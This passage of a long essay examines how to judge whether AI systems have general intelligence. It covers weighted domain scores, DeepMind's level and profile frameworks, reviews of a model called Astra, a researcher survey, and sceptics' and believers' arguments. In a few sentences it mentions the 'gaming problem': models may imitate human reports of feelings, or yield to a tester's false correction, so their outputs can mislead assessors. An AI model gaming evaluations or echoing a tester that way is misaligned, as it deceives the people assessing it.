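Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because some abilities support others. He argues that a slow system can still learn, but a fast one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He would give more weight to abilities that are closely tied to the general factor in people or that other abilities depend on. His sample weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

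His sample weights work against his own complaint that equal weights penalize a zero for memory storage too lightly, because they reduce its weight from 10% to 7%. GPT-5 would score 64% with his weights, 7 points more than with equal ones. He calls the weights illustrative and sensibly wants testers to report how the score changes when the weights do.

The number of domains also affects the total. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an older version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. They also split long-term memory, which the older version treats as one ability, into storage and retrieval, so long-term memory counts twice. If storage and retrieval were combined into one domain, GPT-5's average over the nine domains would be 61%.

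*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but bases half of its generality score on sensorimotor ability. A chatbot with no body and a perfect score in everything else would get 50%. The same research on people can be used to support both schemes, because it shows how people's test scores group into abilities but not how much each ability should count in a machine.

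Reynolds's second objection is that a single test is misleading if a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow. He therefore proposes measuring whether a system's profile of scores stays stable after delays and changes in conditions, whether the system retains what it has learned, and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. He measures the profile's stability by correlating the ten scores before and after a change. Used alone, this correlation would give a perfect result to a system whose scores had all fallen by half. His test of durable learning is more useful, and could distinguish a system that keeps improving at a job from one that starts over each day.

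### Levels and profiles at Google DeepMind

The Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, counts tasks instead of averaging scores. They rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI". Above that level, a competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a virtuoso one the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. A system belongs to a general level if it performs that well on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The framework grades autonomy separately.

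Counting the tasks a system does well doesn't measure how badly it fails at the rest. A system that did better than 80% of skilled adults in nine domains and had no ability in the tenth could still be rated competent in general. If the tenth domain were memory storage, a grader could exclude the system for failing the requirement to learn new skills, but only by deciding that learning within a session isn't enough.

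According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, analysts at the research firm Forrester classify Astra as an early form of competent AGI because of how it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They also accept that it learns only within a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable. Their classification depends on Forrester's own criteria, and someone who required lasting learning would reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

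Google DeepMind published a second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Morris co-wrote it, as did Shane Legg, whose formula with Hutter gives every agent a single number. The new framework instead produces a "cognitive profile" of strengths and weaknesses. As *Gubernaut* (2026) summarises the protocol, testers give the system new tasks that target particular faculties, collect results from people on the same tasks, and then compare the system with the whole range of human results.

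Comparing a system's score with the scores of a range of people is more informative than setting a pass mark. A score of 40% could be poor on a test where nearly everyone gets 90%, and excellent on one where the average person gets 20%. The framework lacked good tests for some faculties when it appeared, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build them.

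### Checklists of indicators

All these schemes score systems on what they do. *Gubernaut* describes the 2026 framework as neutral about mechanism, and neither Hendrycks nor Fourati gives any points for a world model, a workspace or a loop. Someone who wants to include findings about mechanism could borrow a method from research on consciousness.

In their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 properties drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, contributes a workspace with limited capacity. The researchers examined how several AI systems were built to see which properties each had. They didn't set a pass mark. A system with more of the properties is a better candidate for consciousness, and how much better depends on how plausible the theories behind them are.

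Suppose someone gives global workspace theory a probability of 0.4 and thinks a workspace is irrelevant if the theory is false. Before examining a system, she gives it a 0.10 probability of being conscious and a 0.5 probability of having a workspace. If she finds no workspace, her probability of consciousness drops to 0.06, because the system can be conscious only if the theory is false. If she finds one, the probability rises to 0.14, the weighted average of 0.20 if the theory is true and 0.10 if it is false. Both changes are modest because she doubts the theory.

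A similar list for general intelligence would need theories that explain how a system comes to be competent at unfamiliar problems. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't do this. As Reynolds notes, it describes which abilities go together in people without explaining why. The list would also need:

- Properties that researchers can check by intervention, such as a world model whose alteration changes the system's answers in the right way.
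- An estimate of how often each property occurs in systems with and without general intelligence, which is hard to obtain when people disagree about which systems have it.
- An allowance for overlap, since a workspace and a world model may both result from the same training.

Only some items on the consciousness list would carry over to general intelligence. A loop inside the network may matter for consciousness, but the unfolding argument suggests it isn't a separate requirement for competence. A workspace is a better candidate, because removing Claude's workspace made the model fail at two-step questions.

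Reynolds describes intelligence as a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working under stress, much as shared ancestry and reproduction keep the traits of a species together. But he tests for those mechanisms from the outside, by changing the conditions and repeating the tests. This is often the better method for intelligence, because a tester can measure competence directly. Butlin and Long had to look inside because of the gaming problem. For intelligence, a list of internal properties would be most useful for predicting performance on tasks that nobody has set yet.

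### Astra and the proposed tests

AGI Society's review of Astra tried to compare the system with the whole history of proposed tests. It names nearly twenty tests, benchmarks and frameworks, including Turing's imitation game, the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, which asks whether a machine could do ordinary paid jobs. Another, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, has its own rule for adding up evidence. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they would count success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus is also a co-author of the definition that averages ten domains.

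Few of the proposals match tests that anyone has run on Astra itself. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case, because ARC Prize ran it independently. OpenAI also reports results on newer benchmarks, including 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain.

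Diario TI reports that the review separates direct results, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. The review concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is an AGI. Separating untested abilities from failures is important because how they are scored can decide the total. If a system averages 80% in five domains and nobody has tested the other five, its overall average could be anything from 40% to 90%.

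Filling such gaps with results from other systems produces a profile that doesn't describe any one system. If one model passes a conversation test, a second proves theorems and a third keeps a diary of its work, none of them has shown all three abilities. A newer model can often do what its predecessor could, so a result from GPT-4.5 is some evidence about Astra. But GPT-4.5 did best in the Turing test when prompted to play a teenager who doesn't know much. In that role it would presumably do badly in a mathematics exam, so even two results from the same model may reflect behaviour it can't show at the same time.

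### Whether to pool the scores at all

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace disputes over scores to two views of what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, so they think it makes sense to combine tests into a ranking. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to its own circumstances, with no common scale, so they would report each domain separately instead of adding up the scores.

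One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. This works well on featureless ground but would be disastrous in a forest, where an animal has to steer around obstacles and can use landmarks. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem of finding a route in different ways. A pluralist replies that the observer has imposed the common problem, and that it is a mistake to rank ants and people as navigators.

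Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that suits its circumstances counts as intelligent, as this view implies, nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The pluralist objection is also less convincing for AI systems than for ants, because testers can give a model and a person the same contract to check or the same program to repair, and compare the results without assuming that they share a common capacity. The objection is much more convincing against total scores, because the results don't determine how much weight checking a contract should get relative to repairing a program.

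Some comparisons can be made without adding up the scores. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains and better in seven, so its total is higher with any positive weights, and so is any generalised mean unless a shared zero reduces both scores to zero. It also falls short of full marks in eight domains, so no positive weights could bring it up to the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. Only the size of the remaining gap depends on the weights, and people are quoting that size when they say that AI is halfway to general intelligence.

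## Which indicators are held to be decisive

The size of that gap matters less to people who think one kind of evidence settles the question, though they disagree about which kind.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put breadth first in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), comparing the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow by later standards but could run any kind of program. Chen and colleagues also rely on broad performance, while Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus both think that language models lack a reliable model of how the world works, though they propose different remedies. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires engagement with meaning. Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, requires an intellect that he thinks no machine could have.

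| Who | What they put first | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Breadth, and learning a task from a prompt | They name no failure |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad and strong performance | No exact threshold, since they think any would be arbitrary |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skills | A system that learns any skill a human can, as efficiently |
| LeCun | A learned model of the physical world, for planning actions | By implication, reliable planning in unfamiliar physical situations |
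| Marcus | Symbolic structures and causal models | Success at eight of ten set tasks |
| Floridi | Engagement with meaning | He names nothing, according to Gilestro |
| Feser | An immaterial intellect | No finding could, only a philosophical argument |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give in-context learning special weight because it lets a model attempt tasks its engineers didn't have in mind. One of their examples asks for "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A system that can follow such a definition can attempt anything that someone can describe. They also distinguish empirical critics, who predict that a method won't work, from prescriptive critics, who insist that a system be built a particular way, even if it passes a well-made test. A system that passes such a test refutes the empirical prediction. Agüera y Arcas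 and Norvig reject the prescriptive demand, saying that if passing the test isn't enough, someone should improve the test.

LeCun's objection is empirical. In a 2022 podcast interview, he predicted that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes this down. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly, which refutes the prediction but only partly weakens his position. He holds that a system must learn how the world responds to its actions, from something like video, and then plan with that knowledge, and answering a question about a table doesn't test planning. A robot that tidied unfamiliar kitchens using a model trained almost entirely on text would be much stronger evidence against him.

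Marcus accepts neural networks as part of a solution but thinks a robust system also needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Success on the ten tasks he set with Miles Brundage could show that a system is general without settling this claim. An agent that writes and runs code uses a symbolic system, the programming language, so Marcus and his opponents could both cite its success as evidence for their views.

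Feser makes a non-empirical argument, which he takes from the philosopher James Ross. Suppose an adding machine has only ever received numbers below 57. Its answers fit both addition and "quaddition", an operation that the philosopher Saul Kripke invented. Quaddition gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Feser holds that no physical fact about the machine settles which of the two it computes, whereas a person can think specifically of addition. He concludes that this kind of thinking isn't a physical process, so no computer can do it.

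No test score or discovery inside a network could count against Feser's argument. A philosopher could still attack it, for example by arguing that human thoughts are just as indeterminate, or that a machine's design fixes what it computes. Even if Feser is right, his conclusion has little bearing on competence. A machine that gives the correct sum whenever anyone asks is good at adding, whether or not it is thinking of addition.

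*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. This explanation fits Floridi and Feser well. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet also disagree with the believers about what systems will be able to do, and further results could settle much of the disagreement about capabilities.

### A survey of researchers

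In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers, most of them at universities, which criteria matter for calling something intelligent and which of these criteria current language models lack. The researchers answered between November 2024 and January 2025.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current models |
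|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. Researchers chose much the same criteria whatever their field or career stage, so different definitions probably don't explain most of their disagreement about the models, though they may still have meant different things by "reasoning". The right-hand column is less reliable than the left, because 47% of respondents didn't list embodiment as lacking even though ChatGPT has no body.

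About 45% of the cognitive scientists called the models intelligent, compared with about 14% of the computational linguists. Too few philosophers took part to say much about their views. The survey asked about intelligence rather than general intelligence specifically, and it predates GPT-5, so it is a poor guide to opinion in late 2026. Its finding about tests may be less dated: 62% thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately, and tests of generalisation had the most support, at 37%.

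In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas says that ordinary people readily call the models intelligent, while experts have qualms. He suspects that experts have more invested in older theories, or in their own exceptional intelligence. The survey by Højer and colleagues partly fits this, since 77% of senior researchers but only 44% of students denied that the models were intelligent. But it also found that researchers who aim to create intelligent systems were more likely to say that such systems already exist. Both sides have something to gain, so their motives don't show who is right.

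### How much a system's origin matters

When another commenter at Daily Nous asked Maudlin whether good enough test results could ever persuade him that a system is intelligent, he replied, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." He thinks people attribute intelligence to others when they have good reason to believe that the others produce answers in much the same way they themselves do. He would attribute intelligence even to an alien made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did, but not to a model that engineers built.

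Nobody can yet say in detail how a brain reasons, so Maudlin uses a system's history as a clue to how it works inside. That clue matters less once people can examine those workings directly. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that interpretability research can now supplement behavioural evidence with evidence about what a model encodes and how it uses that information.

Gilestro's thought experiment about an identical model from an alien probe can be used to calculate how quickly a model's origin could come to matter less. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model solves some kind of problem by a general method. She puts the probability at 0.20 if engineers trained the model on human text and 0.60 if it came from the probe. Researchers then alter the model's internal states, and its answers change as they would if it used a general method. Suppose this result is nine times as probable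 if the model has such a method as if it does not.

| Evidence | Trained on human text | Alien probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One such result | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Two independent results | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

These invented numbers assume that the result is equally informative in both cases. That assumption is reasonable for experiments on internal states but often false for behaviour, because of the gaming problem, so behavioural results tend to narrow the difference more slowly.

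Researchers have done experiments of this kind only on narrow tasks, and mostly on small or older models, so Astra's origin should still count for most of what it does. Knowing the origin also helps testers decide where to look for weaknesses, such as in fields that people have written little about. But a system's origin can't negate an ability the system has already demonstrated, since the model from the probe and its twin from the laboratory would prove the same theorems.

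Vannacci gives origin more weight than this. He says the concept of intelligence comes from human minds. The only evidence of AGI he would accept is behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. But every output of a computer program comes from the operations it carries out, so no program with a known mechanism could supply that evidence, however capable it was. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but his condition seems to rule it out for any machine whose builders understand how it runs.

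### Lessons from research on animals

Psychologists who study animals have argued about similar inferences for more than a century. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now called Morgan's Canon, that we should never explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. He had watched his fox terrier learn to open a gate. The dog pushed his head between the railings until he lifted the latch by accident, then got faster with practice. Morgan attributed the skill to trial and error, though a visitor who saw only the finished skill might have thought the dog understood latches.

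This is a good argument from origin. It also implies that a dog that had learned only a movement should do badly with a different kind of latch. If an animal copes with such a change, it is less likely to have learned only a movement. Gilestro, whose laboratory studies insects, cites a 2017 experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When the observers tried it alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one further away. If they had simply been copying, they would have rolled the distant ball.

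The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to credit animals with human-like abilities. He argued that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. His argument depends on the species being related. Chimpanzees and people inherited much of their psychology from a common ancestor, but a language model resembles people because it was trained on what they wrote. Such training can produce similar words without similar processes, so a match in behaviour is weaker evidence in a model than in an ape.

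The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for holding animals or machines to an inflated idea of human thinking. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this mistake with the way language models handled an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models often gave that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Both people and models seem to match a familiar question to a familiar answer too quickly, and nobody concludes from the Ark question that people can't reason.

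Grzankowski and colleagues also draw on work by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf about anthropocentric bias. One form of this bias is to treat every failure as a missing ability and overlook obstacles that people don't face. Models that miscounted the r's in "strawberry", for example, received the word as a few multi-letter tokens and had no direct access to its letters. Another is to assume that only the human method can be general. The network that does clock arithmetic with trigonometry shows that this assumption can be wrong. But even when an obstacle explains a failure, anyone who needs the letters counted still gets the wrong number.

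### Gilestro's seven tests

Gilestro turns such lessons into seven tests to identify scepticism that no evidence could change. He applies them to several critics of AI and considers Floridi, who calls AI "agency without intelligence", the clearest case. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues from the premises that intelligence requires engagement with meaning and that language models work statistically on the form of texts, not on their meaning. On these premises, the models lack intelligence however well they perform. Floridi compares finding meaning in their output to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in things such as clouds.

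In Gilestro's scheme, failing one structural test is enough to show that a position is closed to evidence. The other tests identify symptoms, which matter only when a critic relies on them wholesale.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Gilestro's verdict on Floridi |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability (structural) | What evidence would change your mind? | He names none |
| Invisible absence (structural) | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? | Yes, it is understanding |
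| Ontological precedence (structural) | Does the conclusion follow from what the system is, whatever it does? | Yes, from describing it as statistical |
| Consistency (symptom) | Would you apply this standard to people? | No |
| Goalposts (symptom) | Did the criteria change after systems met them? | Yes, from weak performance to mechanism |
| Mechanism (symptom) | Do you object to how the system gets its results? | Yes |
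| Contamination (symptom) | Does learning from examples disqualify it? | Doesn't apply |

Floridi's premise about form needs separate support, because a network may have to represent what a text is about in order to predict it well. For instance, the Othello network's internal board tracks the position that the moves describe. Floridi could reply that this still isn't meaning, but then he would have to say what would count as meaning. Gilestro offers to withdraw the charge if Floridi does this.

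Gilestro also describes the problem in terms of probability. If real intelligence requires an extra property, E, that affects neither a system's behaviour nor anything researchers could find inside it, then every finding has a likelihood ratio of 1 for E and leaves a person's belief about E unchanged. Electrons are also invisible, but their existence can be tested because they have effects that experiments could have failed to find.

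Gilestro's most striking example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman whom eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned in 1772 because printers did not believe that an African had written her poems. They confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, without naming anything in the poems that she could have improved. Gilestro says he is comparing only the form of the reasoning. Even that comparison is limited, because Jefferson had no good evidence for his low expectations, whereas a model's training history is evidence about how it may work.

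The seven tests are good questions but less decisive than Gilestro suggests. By his own account, the other structural tests reduce to ontological precedence, so a position that fails all of them has only one fault. It is also sometimes valid to draw a conclusion from what a thing is. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of who printed it. Floridi's reasoning would be sound if "intelligence" were that kind of word. Gilestro's objection works because he defines intelligence as an ability, and a thing's origin can't settle whether it has an ability. Floridi may therefore be right about meaning, but he gives no reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task.

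Gilestro also seems to misapply the test of falsifiability to Loru and colleagues' study of news ratings. Whatever the study's weaknesses, evidence could have counted against its main claim. Loru and colleagues checked how well the models rated outlets from web addresses alone. If the ratings had been much worse, that would have suggested that the models relied on reading the pages.

### Debunking arguments

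Grzankowski and colleagues examine sceptical arguments that accept a model's good results but dispute that they show a mental ability. One such argument is that the results aren't robust. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she probably hasn't learned arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to a model that fails after small changes in wording. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this in principle but think it rarely settles anything, because the sceptic has to rule out other explanations for the failure and decide how new a test question must be. Changing the names in a story hardly makes a new problem, but people also do better on problems that resemble ones they know.

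Their caution makes sense for beliefs and other mental states, which are their main concern. It is less persuasive for general intelligence, because fragile performance is itself a lack of competence. The student's sums are unreliable whatever the reason for her failures.

A different approach appeals to a model's training or mechanism. Some sceptics say that these already explain its behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that it can reason. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for this:

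- Competition: accepting the sceptic's explanation must require rejecting the one that involves reasoning.
- Better explanation: the sceptic's explanation must be better overall, and being simpler isn't always enough.

Training to predict text and an ability to reason are often not competing explanations of what a model does. To predict the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small logic problem, so training on prediction may be how it learned to reason. Reports of feelings are different, because a model may produce them by imitating the human reports in its training data, which is known as the gaming problem.

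Grzankowski and colleagues object that "it only predicts the next token" fits any output, so it can't be used to predict a particular one. They are right about the slogan but too dismissive of explanations from training in general. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2024) reasoned from the training task that models should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where its probability shouldn't matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. Their explanation correctly predicted where GPT-4's decoding would fail, though it doesn't show that GPT-4 had no ability to decode.

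Other sceptics say that a system with the wrong kind of history cannot have certain abilities. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, partly because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. For this argument to succeed, sceptics must show that understanding requires such a history and that training provides no substitute. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what speakers intend because this helps it predict what they write, or through later training on people's ratings of its answers.

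### What would change a believer's mind

Sceptics can fairly ask believers the same question. Gilestro sets three conditions for a good answer: it must describe a test someone could run, apply the same standard to people, and commit to a result in advance. He also thinks researchers should now ask which failures would justify no longer calling a system intelligent.

Agüera y Arcas told Poggio Lab that the models are "jagged", meaning uneven, but general. He accepts that longer contexts have not given them long-term memory, and that they do worse in long exchanges because they cannot disregard earlier instructions, but he treats these as problems still to solve. He says that LaMDA, which was "really dumb" by later standards, convinced him in 2021 that the rest was a matter of scale and adjustment. With such a low standard, it is hard to see what failure of a current system could count against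 his view.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim in their essay that the best models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, that can be stated in ordinary language and that has a measurable result. Testers could check this by drawing 200 such tasks at random from ordinary work. If the best model failed at 60 that most adults could do, the true failure rate would probably be between 24% and 36%, and "pretty much any" would be false. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could choose the highest failure rate their claim allows, as long as they chose it before the test.

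Chen and colleagues hold that evidence for general intelligence accumulates, so they should let evidence against it accumulate too. Their observation that people also make mistakes answers complaints about isolated errors. It wouldn't answer a finding that models stop succeeding in most fields when the problems take an unfamiliar form that people can handle, or that a model is no better at a job after six months than after a week. However, requiring improvement on the job would also exclude some people with amnesia.

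Even believers such as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend improving any test that turns out to be inadequate, and Gilestro agrees that a single revision can be reasonable. Believers often complain that critics move the goalposts, and the complaint is fair when a critic can't explain what was wrong with the old test, or when most people would fail the new one.

### Sceptics who name their evidence

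Gilestro also lists sceptical positions that he takes seriously. Their proponents accept the results about performance and internal states but hold that something is still missing. Some of the positions concern bodies or social practices, which he thinks are mostly relevant to meaning and selfhood. Others bear more directly on intelligence, and researchers could test them.

One alternative explanation is that models simulate people who reason, without reasoning themselves. Karvonen's chess network offers some support, because it seemed to imitate weak players when the board position looked like theirs. If simulation were the whole explanation, a model should struggle to go beyond what its human sources could have written. New proofs of open problems are evidence that it isn't, provided mathematicians confirm that the proofs are correct and new.

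Another view is that using language requires recognising standards of correctness, not just producing text that happens to meet them. A tester could tell a model that a correct step in its proof is wrong, and later point out a real mistake. A system that recognises the standard should defend the correct step and repair the mistake. A system that accepts both objections is following the tester rather than the rules of proof.

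Sceptics about grounding require words to connect with perception and action. Gilestro suggests examining models trained on both images and text, and whether researchers can recover world models from them. In a more demanding test, researchers would describe an unfamiliar tool to a robot in writing, then check whether it could pick out the tool and use it. Success would show that the system can apply words to things, though a philosopher might still say that meaning requires more.

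Doubts that the models can handle new kinds of problem or keep learning at work bear most directly on general intelligence, because the definition requires competence on unfamiliar problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' demand for transfer is one such objection. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly meet it, but Opus 5's difficulty with unfamiliar combinations of rules shows that success on one set of new games may not carry over to another. Having a model work for months in an unfamiliar job would test both doubts.

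Kenny Easwaran, writing at Daily Nous, doubts that people and models belong on one scale of generality. He thinks that people are clearly more general than thermostats and probably more general than bacteria, but that some animals, corporations and neural networks are too different from people to rank against them, because each handles problems that the others can't. This claim can be tested, since it would be false for any model that could do everything people can.
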